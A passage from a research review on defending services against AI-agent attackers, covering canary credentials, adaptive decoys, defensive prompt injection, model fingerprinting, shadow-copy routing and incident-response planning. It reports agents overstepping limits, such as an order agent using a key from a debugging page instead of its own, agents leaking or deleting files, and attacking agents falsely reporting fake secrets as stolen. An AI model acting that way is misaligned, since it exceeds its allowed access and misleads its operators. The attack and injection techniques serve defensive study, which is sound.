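In one of the runs with the 9.7-billion-parameter model, three of the five attackers used the canary key. They lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service showed them the decoy, and the other agents kept theirs. No records left the service, but this can't be attributed to the decoy alone, because all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist. In another run, the agents shared one computer and ran out of time before the defences revoked anyone's access.

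In the remaining run, which used the 4-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debugging page anyway, used the key displayed there instead of its own, and lost its access.

This happened once, with a very small model, and the legitimate agent in the previous run saw the bait but didn't use it. But larger models also use credentials they come across, as they did in the break-ins during security tests in the summer of 2026. A canary alarm set off by an AI agent is therefore good evidence that the agent has overstepped, but not that anyone is attacking. Ghifiardi recommends narrow responses that a team can reverse, such as the 15-minute revocation. That would be reasonable for the retailer whether or not there is an attack, because an order agent that uses passwords it finds instead of its own should be stopped until someone has looked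 into it.

### When the agent has to explore

Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, has published much better results. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises 951 attack runs by ten leading models in a test account on Amazon's cloud. The models took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a canary raised an alarm before the first critical action, typically eight minutes earlier. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 further runs with the ARTEX framework. All of them touched a canary, most within five minutes.

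Tracebit has an interest in these figures, since it calls AI attackers an "existential threat" to its own business in *deception vs autonomous ai attackers*. But its results don't contradict Ghifiardi's. An attacker in Tracebit's tests starts with few permissions and has to search the account for a way to get more, which gives it many chances to pick up a canary, while Ghifiardi's agent only had to read one page. Canaries therefore belong where an intruder has to search, such as password stores and configuration files, and the real credentials should be removed from those places first if possible.

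An alert might wait ten minutes in an analyst's queue, which is longer than the eight minutes available. A defender agent that revokes access in under a second can use nearly all of that time. It can also plant a new canary during an incident to check a suspicion. If the order agent behaves oddly but isn't clearly malicious, the defender agent could add a fake password to a folder the task doesn't require and see whether the order agent uses it.

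Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that attackers can prompt their agents to recognise honeypots. A team therefore can't assume that a canary that works today will keep working.

### Decoys that adapt their replies

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tried to make a decoy more tempting when it sits beside a real weakness. Their test website had a flaw that exposed its database and, at a separate address, a decoy. A language model writes the decoy's replies, basing them on the real website to keep them consistent. The first replies give only faint signs of a flaw, but the signs get stronger if the attacker keeps probing. Eventually the decoy asks for an API key, the credential an agent uses to reach its language model, and an agent that is fooled sends its own.

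The researchers tested eight penetration-testing agents, each with two models, and ran every combination three times. Without a decoy, agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of the 48 runs (95.8%). With AgentTrap, they exploited it in 38 (79.2%). They succeeded in 44 runs with a simpler decoy that always gave the same reply, and in 43 with one that asked for the key after a fixed number of requests.

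Eight fewer attacks succeeded with AgentTrap, and two agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of the eight. In the other cases, the difference was at most one run in three, which could easily be chance. Four of the eight agents (AIDA, Claude Code, pentest-ai and PentAGI) succeeded every time, with or without the decoy. Roughly four attacks in five still reached the real database, so this decoy would be a poor substitute for fixing the flaw.

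AgentTrap obtained the attacker's API key in nine runs (18.8%), all with the agents CAI and PentestAgent. The agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, was safe because it runs its attack tools in an isolated environment that can't reach the key. The same isolation would protect a company's own agents from a malicious website that tried to steal their keys this way.

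Other researchers go further and move the attacker away from the real service. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes a defense that plants decoys and sends a suspected attacker's requests to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the service.

### Instructions aimed at the attacker's model

A decoy can also contain text intended to change what the attacking model does, a technique called defensive prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents an early example, Mantis, which ran fake services that were easy to break into. Once an agent had broken in, Mantis added hidden instructions to the service's reply. Waiting for the break-in helped confirm that the visitor was hostile, and the researchers found that it also made the agent easier to steer.

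Mantis could trap the agent in an endless series of pointless steps or get it to open the attacker's computer to the defender. It worked more than 95% of the time against models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used only test machines because breaking into an attacker's computer raises legal and ethical problems. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes newer decoys that ran a security firm's code inside ARTEX in lab tests without any prompt injection. The same legal and ethical problems would apply to these decoys.

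Models have since become much harder to instruct in this way. For *Say Shibboleth*, two of Mantis's creators and their colleagues put a standard injected instruction on a decoy server, asking the visiting agent to report which model it was. Five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacked the server in 30 runs, and none gave its true name. In all 21 runs where the researchers could check the agent's reasoning, the agent identified the text as prompt injection, and in 12 of them it then called the server a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operators what they had found.

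A newly written injection might work better than this one, which had been public for two years. But a defender who wants to watch an intruder quietly is better off with no injection than with one that exposes the decoy.

Tracebit tried a different approach in July 2026. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes canaries containing a short text on a subject that the attacker's model, or the company that runs it, refuses to handle. Reading the text triggers the model's own safety measures, which halt the attack without the model having to obey any instruction. Criminals had already used the same trick against AI-based malware scanners.

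Across 152 runs with five models, the share of attacks that gained administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93% to zero. Some attacks continued, but every run that achieved anything also set off a canary.

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that this works only against models with such safety measures, and expects more attackers to run models without them, which Tracebit hadn't tested. The text can also halt a company's own agents if they come across it. Tracebit suggests choosing subjects that stop only other developers' models, but that wouldn't stop attackers who use the same model as the company.

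In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested a broader set of nine deceptions, including false documents and services that waste an attacker's time, on seven models. The attacking agents reached at least one objective, such as reading protected data, in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries alone and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine deceptions added. These counts exclude runs that ended in a refusal.

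The most effective single deception may have been a fake security report that described the real targets as canaries. With four of the models, it cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. A retailer that tried this would have to make sure its own engineers and agents didn't believe the report.

OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs with all nine deceptions in place, and Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. But the deceptions slowed the attackers down. After five minutes, 41 of the 71 ordinary runs had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 runs with all nine deceptions. This delay may matter more than the final success rate for a defender agent that can act in seconds.

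In *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, Townsend (2026) highlights a 23-fold rise in the cost per successful attack. According to Tracebit, the models' running costs rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9, so most of the increase comes from paying for runs that achieved little or nothing. Tracebit also left the account's real weaknesses open in every test. Ghifiardi's second study suggests that closing them would have prevented many of the attacks without decoys, although companies can only close the weaknesses they know about.

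### Working out which model is attacking

Decoys can also gather evidence about the attacker's software. If two break-ins use the same unusual combination of model and harness (the program that runs the model's tool calls), they may be connected. Knowing the model would help a defender choose decoys that work against it. This evidence doesn't reveal who is responsible, since thousands of people may use the same software.

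The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* require an agent to give identifying information before it can get something it wants. One imitates a server that holds passwords for electrical substations. The agent must state which model it uses before it can connect, and the request looks like a routine part of connecting. To get the passwords, it must then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change.

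Agents often give a false name first, usually that of an older model. One agent running Grok 4.6 called itself GPT-4o, gave its real name about three minutes later, and used 69 different names in all. Pasquini and colleagues discarded placeholders and retired models, then took the first valid name that remained. This simple rule identified the correct model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy.

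If an agent gives no valid name, its writing can still identify it. The method breaks each text into overlapping strings of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to strings that few texts contain. It averages the results for one attacker, compares them with stored averages for known models, and picks the closest match by cosine similarity. With 15 candidate models, a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. Using writing alone, the method was right 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another. Using valid names where agents gave them, and writing otherwise, raised overall accuracy to between 90% and 92%.

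The researchers built a decoy to identify the harness from technical behavior the model doesn't control. Some harnesses partly hide passwords before the model sees them, so the agent sends back a shortened password. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they run several tool calls at once. The decoy identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, though there were only four to choose from.

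Attackers can tell their agents to lie about which model they are. When the researchers instructed six models to give a particular false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying models by name fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. Writing is therefore a more reliable clue than the name when a defender expects lies, at least for models whose writing the defender has already collected. An attacker who also disguised the agent's writing style might defeat both methods, but the experiment didn't test that.

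### Decoys for a company's own agents

Decoys can also show when a company's own agent misbehaves. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes using them to detect and stop agents that exceed their assigned scope or escape their isolated environments.

Careful placement can reduce the risk that a legitimate agent triggers a decoy. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) proposes a design in which the software that runs the tool calls keeps the real credentials, and the model sees only fake ones, called canaries. The order agent could still query the database, because that software would add the real password to each request. If a canary then appeared in a message to a customer, the retailer would know that the agent had leaked something it had read, but the leaked password would be useless. The prototype checks only the agent's written output, so the retailer would need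 a second check to catch an agent that sent the canary out inside a tool call.

Another option is a decoy tool. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds fake tools with tempting names to the list of tools an agent can use, and any attempt to call one raises an alarm. The detector also raises an alarm, with slightly lower confidence, if a fake tool's name appears in the incoming text. A customer who had read about the decoy could trigger this second alarm by typing the name into the chat. The retailer's defender agent might log such a message, but it should end the session only if the order agent tries to call the tool.

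## Can an attacker be moved to a copy of the system instead of being cut off?

A decoy works only if the attacker chooses to touch it. A defender agent can instead send all of an attacker's further requests to a shadow copy of the service. If someone started uploading malicious photos to the furniture retailer's website, their later requests would go to a second website that looked the same but held only records of invented customers.

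Blocking the attacker's address or ending the session is simpler, but the attacker notices and can return from another address, appearing to be a new visitor. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*, Cloudflare found that blocking programs that copy websites without permission alerts their operators, who then change their approach. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a service that instead leads such programs through linked pages of AI-generated text.

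*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, cautions that redirecting an attacker to an isolated system delays containment, which gives the attacker time to gain more access or break into other systems. It tells teams to consult their lawyers first. An earlier NIST guide called the same move a form of containment. The move does contain the attack if the website is the only way in, but if the attacker has also copied the database password, the defender agent still has to revoke it.

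### Two older designs

Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, used a copy of a web server to check whether requests that a detector found unusual were attacks. The detector sent these requests to the copy, which had extra checks for memory errors and shared its data with the real server. If the checks found an attack, the system discarded any changes the request had made and blocked repeats. Otherwise, the visitor got the normal reply after a short delay. Because a false alarm caused only this delay, engineers could make the detector very sensitive. The checks added 20% to 50% to the server's work, but only for requests sent to the copy.

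Honey-patches followed in 2014. An ordinary patch makes an attack fail, so the attacker knows to look for another flaw. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a program that can be tricked into reading past the end of a list. The ordinary patch checks for this and stops the program, while the honey-patch makes the same check but passes the attacker's connection to an isolated decoy, where the attack appears to work. Defenders can only honey-patch flaws they already know about.

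### A trap planned from the source code

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, by researchers at Soongsil University in Seoul, extends the idea to flaws the defender hasn't found. Before any attack, two AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 study the application. One reads its code and settings, probes a test copy and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. The other uses that list to design decoy pages and endpoints, hints that lead to them, canary credentials and detection rules. Automatic checks reject any decoy whose address already exists on the real application.

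During an attack, a router directs each client's requests according to the plan. The router is an ordinary program with no language model in it.

| State | What puts a client in it | Where requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every client starts here | Real service |
| Suspect | A request that resembles a known type of attack, or five "page not found" errors within 20 requests | Real service |
| Confirmed | Using a canary credential, opening a decoy, or sending an attack-like request to a place on the list | Shadow copy |

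A client never moves back to an earlier state. The request that confirms a client as an attacker already goes to the copy, which has its own network, storage and fake secret. The router also delays deceptive replies by two to four seconds to slow the attacker down.

The experiment had three arms: no defence, this static plan, and an augmented version of the plan. In the augmented version, Opus 4.8 reads a confirmed attacker's traffic up to three times and adds new decoys to the copy. The router also has stricter rules. For example, it confirms a client as an attacker if the client makes 20 requests while under suspicion or is about to receive the real secret.

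The attacking agents got a web address and eight possible goals, such as reading a secret file or running a command, but no description of the flaw. Their instructions warned them to distrust convenient shortcuts. In the first experiment, Opus 4.8 attacked 40 applications from CVE-Bench, a public collection of web software with known critical flaws. The researchers had developed the deception on these applications with this attacker, so they could expect good results there. They then repeated the test with ARTEX, the framework criminals have used, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Finally, they tested ARTEX on 20 applications they had not used in designing the deception.

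### Where the exploits landed

| Attacker and applications | Defence | Real service compromised | Exploit worked only on the copy | Fake secret reported as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 from CVE-Bench | None | 26 | No copy | None planted |
| Opus 4.8, 40 from CVE-Bench | Static plan | 5 | Not recorded | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, 40 from CVE-Bench | Augmented | 1 | Not recorded | 0 |
| ARTEX, 40 from CVE-Bench | None | 20 | No copy | None planted |
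| ARTEX, 40 from CVE-Bench | Static plan | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| ARTEX, 40 from CVE-Bench | Augmented | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new | None | 15 | No copy | None planted |
| ARTEX, 20 new | Static plan | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| ARTEX, 20 new | Augmented | 0 | 14 | 6 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 CVE-Bench runs against the static plan were valid. ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven runs, and the researchers couldn't set up the applications for the other two. The seven runs that used the web tool didn't compromise the real service either.

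A broken test can also produce a row of zeros, so the researchers gave the real service's grader the correct secret for 20 applications. The grader always accepted the correct secret and rejected the copy's fake one.

The most informative cases are the 30 applications that ARTEX compromised when they were undefended and that also have a valid run against the static plan. The plan protected all 30. The upper end of the researchers' 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 11.6%, because a defence that fails that often would still protect all 30 about one time in 40 (0.884³⁰ ≈ 0.025). Over all 51 valid runs, the upper end is 7.0%. These limits apply to the tested applications, each attacked once under each condition, and the failure rate on a retailer's website could be higher.

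ARTEX also kept a memory between runs, which the researchers hadn't intended. In 22 of its 176 runs, it retrieved records from an earlier attack on the same application. Leaving those applications out didn't remove the static plan's advantage.

The router protected the real services mostly by moving working attacks to the copy rather than preventing them. The researchers ran the same grader on the real service and on the copy, and ARTEX's exploits worked on the copy in 26 of the 51 valid runs against the static plan. If the decoys had merely confused ARTEX, its exploits would have failed on both. On the new applications, ARTEX broke into 12 copies, compared with 15 real services when there was no defence, a difference small enough to be chance.

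A successful attack on the copy would prove to the retailer that the real website has the same flaw. The copy's logs would show engineers what to fix. Until they fixed it, any client the router hadn't confirmed could still use the flaw.

### The requests that arrive first

Against the static plan, the router confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new applications. In a typical run, the copy then served more than 93% of ARTEX's requests.

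In 28 of the 51 valid runs, the confirming signal was an attack-like request to a place on the plan's list. In the other 23, it came from various decoys. The decoys were needed because the list included the vulnerable code in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. In one run where the list missed that code, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent upload page before it opened a decoy. The static plan's router treats such a flood only as suspect. The augmented router's 20-request rule would have moved that client to the copy within its first few dozen requests.

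In two of the 51 runs, attack-like requests reached the real service before the router confirmed an attack, but none succeeded. Opus 4.8 had more success in the first experiment, where four of its five compromises were working exploits on the real service. In the fifth, it saw the real secret before the router confirmed the attack.

ARTEX was detectable because it had to search for each flaw. An attacker who already knows the flaw, as many did soon after the PHP2Shell fix came out, can skip the search. The researchers' own test exploits for the six easiest new applications needed only two or three requests. If those requests went to a place on the list, the router would move the attacker in time, but otherwise the attack could be over before the client became suspect.

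### False findings in ARTEX's reports

In 55 of ARTEX's 110 valid runs against the two deceptive defences, the secret that the researchers extracted from its results was a planted fake. ARTEX reported the fake as genuine in 30 of these runs and questioned it in seven. In the other 18, the fake appeared only in raw output. In 20 of the 30 runs with false reports, no exploit had worked, even on the copy, so the operator would have read about a successful theft that had not happened.

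Recognising one decoy didn't reliably make ARTEX suspicious of others. In five reports, it called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. In one of these, it dismissed an administrator's password because the login failed, then reported a key from the same file as genuine. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the two attackers differed in too many ways to determine why.

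### A customer in the wrong shop

To look for false positives, the researchers ran a harmless program that followed links around each website. The router kept it classified as normal in 115 of 117 runs. In the other two, it marked the program as suspect but never confirmed it as an attacker. Both of those runs were on an application whose broken links produced a burst of errors.

That is encouraging but limited evidence, because the program didn't log in, search or upload anything. Real customers do all three, and some type odd characters into search boxes. If the retailer had 20,000 visitors a day and the router wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 as an attacker, 20 people a day would be shopping on the copy. Their orders could be confirmed but never delivered, since the copy has its own storage and the router never moves anyone back. Anagnostakis and colleagues avoided this by sharing data between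 the copy and the real server, but their system checked individual requests and wasn't meant to keep an attacker occupied for half an hour. The retailer would need a way to release customers from the copy, and should probably stop the copy from accepting payments.

Planning cost a median of $2.02 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The router used about 50 MB of memory. Running a second, isolated version of everything the service needs costs more.

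The live model in the augmented version added a median cost of $1.76 to $1.92 per attack, with no clear benefit. Against Opus 4.8, compromises fell from five to one with the augmented version, which could be chance (p = 0.22). In the 51 comparable ARTEX pairs, exploits worked only on the copy 26 times with the static plan and 29 times with the augmented version. Reports of fake secrets rose from 10 to 17, which could also be chance (p = 0.17). So few runs could have missed a moderate benefit. But the model starts work only after the router has moved the attacker, so it has little opportunity to protect the real service. Instructions hidden in an attacker's requests also can't mislead a router that has no language model.

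### Bait that leaves the real service open

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, tried to get the same protection without moving the attacker. Their system adds hints to a website that point to a maintenance login with no password. An attacking agent that logs in finds an imitation computer. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that suits what the agent seems to be looking for. A separate program checks and records what the model makes up, so a password or folder stays the same if the agent comes back to it.

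The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed three replies. Their software then simulated what an attacker would do after each reply and kept the one most likely to hold the attacker's interest.

Four models then attacked 15 CVE-Bench applications, with three attempts at each. Without a defence, the models compromised the application in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs. A set of 13 fixed decoys and planted messages did not change that number. It fell to 19 with Cowrie, a widely used imitation login system, to 13 with a decoy whose replies came from a language model, and to zero with AgentSnare.

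Only about half of the attacking agents' tool calls went to AgentSnare's decoy, and the agents kept returning to the real website. But 648 of their 724 claims of success relied on evidence from the decoy. An agent that thinks it has succeeded has less reason to keep attacking the real website.

The researchers also tried Rouxii, an attacking agent built to recognise decoys. Running on GPT-5.4, it compromised three of the 15 applications when they were undefended and none when they were defended. It was harder to fool than the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent, with 78% of its success claims resting on fake evidence, compared with 97% for the ordinary agent.

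Neither this study nor the Soongsil one compared the two systems directly, and their results of zero depend on different conditions. AgentSnare works only while the attacking agent goes for the bait, because a working exploit sent to the real website would still succeed. The Soongsil router would divert that exploit, but only if it had already confirmed that the client was an attacker. AgentSnare doesn't have to decide who is an attacker, so it can't send a customer to a fake website by mistake, and changing address doesn't help an attacker evade it.

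### Attackers who change identity

The Soongsil researchers gave each attacker a separate entrance, so their router never had to work out which requests came from the same client. On the open internet, the router would have to work this out from something like a session or an address. The system described in *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025), which moves attackers between decoys, tracks them by address. An attacker who switched to a new address would be treated as a normal client again, but would keep everything they had learned so far. If an office shares one address, a single infected laptop could cause everyone there to be sent to the copy.

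Pasquini and colleagues collected clues about an attacker's model and harness that might help the router recognise a returning attacker. A match would be a better reason to watch the session more closely than to move it to the copy immediately.

Blocking has the same weakness. None of the Soongsil study's arms simply blocked confirmed clients, so the study can't show whether moving an attacker works better. A router that returned an error to every confirmed client might also have kept ARTEX out of all 51 real services, with fewer resources. The argument for moving attackers is that they have little reason to change address if they think they're making progress. Cloudflare's experience with website copiers supports this, but the study didn't test it with AI agents.

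### Keeping the copy safe and convincing

Small differences can expose a copy. In seven runs, ARTEX's commands or results included the names of the copy's containers (the isolated packages in which its software ran), which differed from the names on the real service. None of ARTEX's reports suggests that it realized it was in a copy. A delay while the copy starts could also reveal the move, so the honeynet system keeps copies loaded in advance. The retailer's copy would also need believable customers and orders, without using anyone's real data.

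A shadow copy runs vulnerable software, and an attacker may take full control of it. *InferD* (2026) points out that containers can open outgoing connections freely by default, so an attacker could use a decoy to reach other systems. *InferD*'s own decoys only imitate vulnerable software, but their outgoing connections are still blocked by a firewall that runs outside the decoy programs, so a bug in a decoy can't remove the block. A full copy needs a block that holds even if the attacker controls everything inside the copy. NIST's earlier guide notes that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly leaves a compromised system running and the attacker uses it against someone else.

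The block also makes the copy less convincing, because an attacker who tries to download a tool onto it will see the download fail. And each time the retailer changes its website, it has to update the copy and check that no decoy now shares an address with a real page.

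## How does a defender agent choose among these responses?

When the furniture retailer's order agent opens the password file and contacts an unfamiliar address, the defender agent could pause the order agent, revoke its session, shut down the customer database or send the order agent's requests to a shadow copy. The best choice depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm a mistaken response would do and how much damage a correct one would prevent. Engineers can settle these questions beforehand in written rules, let a language model plan a response during the incident, or train a policy in a simulation.

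### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that an attack is under way. If the defender agent acts against legitimate activity, the retailer loses C, the cost of the interruption. If it ignores a real attack, the retailer loses L. Assume for now that acting always prevents the whole loss. On average, acting then costs (1 − p) × C and doing nothing costs p × L, so acting is cheaper when

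p > C / (C + L).

Suppose the theft of the customer database would cost $1,000,000, and shutting the database down by mistake would cost $20,000. Shutting it down is then worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 20,000 / 1,020,000, or about 2%. For a reversible pause that costs $500, the threshold is about 0.05%.

The formula counts C only when there is no attack. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that responses such as isolating a machine do some harm whether or not an attacker controls it. Counting C in both cases changes the threshold to C / L, which makes almost no difference here.

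The probability has to be the share of similar alarms that turn out to be real, which may be far from a detector's raw score. In the earlier example of a company whose agents make a million tool calls a day, only about 1% of the first detector's alarms were real, which would justify the pause but not the shutdown. Of the alarms that remained after the second check, 47% were real, which would justify either.

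The estimate of L matters just as much. At $1,000,000 per attack, a company following the formula would pause on all 1,000 of the first detector's false alarms, at a cost of $500,000 a day. If an attack would really cost only $5,000, the threshold for a pause is 9%, and the company should not pause anything based on that detector alone.

### Late responses and uncertain costs

An attack has usually done some damage before a response takes effect. If the response prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold becomes C / (C + eL).

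| Share of the $1,000,000 loss prevented | Threshold for the $500 pause | Threshold for the $20,000 shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 16.7% |

A late defender therefore needs stronger evidence for an expensive response, because there is less left to save.

The last row also applies when the defender agent can investigate further before acting. Suppose the loss grows by $10,000 a minute, and ten more minutes of investigation would settle whether the attack is real. Waiting puts only $100,000 at risk, so shutting down immediately makes sense only if the probability of a real attack is above about 17%. Pausing immediately makes sense above 0.5%, and it limits the loss while the agent investigates.

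The milder response is often less effective. Suppose the pause prevents only 60% of the loss, because the thief has a copy of the password, while the shutdown prevents all of it. The pause is then better than doing nothing if the probability of a real attack is above about 0.08%. Compared with the pause, the shutdown saves another $400,000 if the attack is real and wastes another $19,500 if it isn't, so it becomes the better choice above 19,500 / 419,500, or about 4.6%. At 3%, the shutdown would be better than doing nothing, but the pause would be better than either.

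Nobody knows C and L exactly, so the formula uses their averages, which can be far from the typical case. Suppose nine in ten intrusions would cost the retailer $10,000 and the tenth would cost $10 million. The average is about $1 million, so the threshold for a shutdown is still 2%. Using the typical $10,000 would raise it to 67%. Similarly, if the $500 pause has a 5% chance of interrupting a payment run and costing $100,000, its average cost is $5,475 and its threshold rises from 0.05% to 0.54%. If a $10 million loss would bankrupt a company, it should set even lower thresholds.

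### Written rules

A security team can do this weighing in advance and write down the results as rules. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which developers write incident-response rules for AI agents largely in ordinary English. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, describes a harmful result to check for, and gives a remedy. For example, one rule for a coding agent is triggered by the tool that runs Python code. The harmful result is a copy of a sensitive file in an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others.

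After every step, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool the agent just used. The agent inspects its surroundings to decide whether the harm described in the check has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a guardrail, a new rule that applies to plans instead of results. After the incident with the copied file, for example, the guardrail blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

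The researchers gave risky tasks to three agents running on GPT-5: a coding agent, an agent in a simulated household and an agent using a web browser. They counted only the tasks in which the agent did something harmful, and judged the outcomes by hand. The totals across all types of risk were:

| Agent | Harmful incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective guardrail written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
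| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 considered reversible | 535 |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The coding results show the drawback of checking a step only after it has run. The researchers treated the other 445 coding incidents as irreversible. Some of these were flawed code that someone could still correct, but in others the agent had already posted sensitive files online or deleted them. At the retailer, a rule about exports would detect the first batch of 500 records only after it had left. If a single tool call exported the whole database, every record would be gone before the check ran, and a guardrail could stop only the next attempt.

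Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test collections, so they knew which kinds of harm to expect. They also had GPT-5 write rules, using three example rules and some sample tasks. GPT-5's rules detected 85% of the coding incidents, 96% of the household ones and 89% of the browser ones. Some were too narrow, such as one that covered metal forks in microwaves but not other metal objects. Others prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file.

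AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks. Zero in 85 tasks is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks, so many may have ended before reaching a step that could set off an alarm.

To test whether the written remedies mattered, the researchers removed them and let the agent work out its own repair. The success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and each repair took about 30% longer. These results support giving a defender agent a list of tested actions.

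The researchers tested the guardrails by running samples of risky tasks three times. In 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. In 100 household tasks, they fell from 67 to five to two. Because the tasks were the same each time and all of them were risky, the experiment doesn't show how well guardrails would stop a new kind of attack or how much legitimate work they would block.

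Detecting an incident took an average of 7 to 12 seconds, and fixing it took another 11 to 26. Harmless tasks took about 40% longer with AIR. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing this delay by running a simple filter first, so that the agent checks only code containing a risky command, such as one that deletes files.

For a security team, a more basic weakness of AIR is that the agent that caused the incident also judges and repairs it. A hijacked order agent might not report itself. A separate defender agent could use the same rules if it had the access to carry out the remedies.

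### Planning with a language model

Rules work best when someone has foreseen the incident. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a planner for incidents that need a new sequence of actions. The researchers trained its 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples from incident records. The model is small enough to run on one graphics processor.

The planner tracks six goals: containing the attack, finding its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring service. It reads the logs and guesses the attacker's tactics. Then it proposes three possible next actions and simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each, predicting which goals every action would achieve. It chooses the action with the shortest average recovery time.

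At the retailer, the three proposals might be to revoke the database password, rebuild the web server or scan every machine. If simulated recoveries that start by revoking the password take five, five and six more steps, and those for the other two proposals average at least seven, the planner revokes the password. It also predicts which alerts should follow. If the real alerts differ, perhaps because the thief holds a second password, GPT-5.2 proposes another explanation and the planner starts again from that explanation.

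The researchers tested the planner on four public collections of incident logs. They report recovery up to 23% faster than with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all since overtaken by newer models. The rates of failed recovery were similar.

"Faster" here refers to a count of actions, not clock time. Each action counted as one unit, plus another if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous, and a plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20. Unplugging an infected server and replacing Windows XP on every server, both part of one plan in the paper, would each count as one unit, although the first takes seconds and the second could take weeks. The result therefore means that the planner wrote shorter plans with less wasted effort, as judged by GPT-5.2. Since the planner also uses GPT-5.2 to revise its conjectures, the grader isn't fully independent.

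The planner's main limitation is its speed. It took an average of 20 minutes to produce a plan of five actions, and at the pace of the earlier theft, the retailer would lose 30,000 records in that time. The planner would be more useful the next morning, when the engineers have to remove the cause and restore service.

The planner also assumes that an attack has happened, so it can't help decide whether a 2% suspicion justifies a shutdown. Its predictions were weakest for normal traffic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.57 at predicting the alerts that such traffic produces, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns. If it started from a false alarm, the mismatch between predicted and real alerts might be of little use.

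When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that training and simulated planning mattered most. Revising the conjecture helped only modestly, perhaps because the plans were short. Gao and colleagues want to test longer incidents, where an early wrong guess would cause damage for longer.

### Policies learned in a simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually adjusts its choices to improve its total score. The result is a policy that maps the current alerts directly to an action. The penalties lead to a trade-off similar to C / (C + L), though the policy never calculates that formula. If the penalty is one point for needlessly restoring a machine and 20 for missing an attack, training favours restoring the machine whenever the probability of an attack is above about 5%. A retailer whose checkout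 would be down during the restoration would need different penalties.

The best-known test of such policies is the CAGE series of challenges from the Technical Cooperation Program, a military research partnership. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) describes the second challenge, CAGE-2, as a simulated company network with 13 machines. The attacker starts with control of one employee's machine. At each of 100 steps, the defender chooses among 145 actions, such as examining a machine, removing a malicious program, restoring a machine or setting up a decoy service. The defender loses points for machines under the attacker's control and for disrupting legitimate services, so a score closer to zero is better.

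*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) describes two scripted attackers. The B-line attacker knows the network's layout and goes straight for the main server, while the Meander attacker searches one part of the network after another. The paper lists CARDIFF, which uses reinforcement learning, as the top entry on the CAGE-2 challenge's leaderboard.

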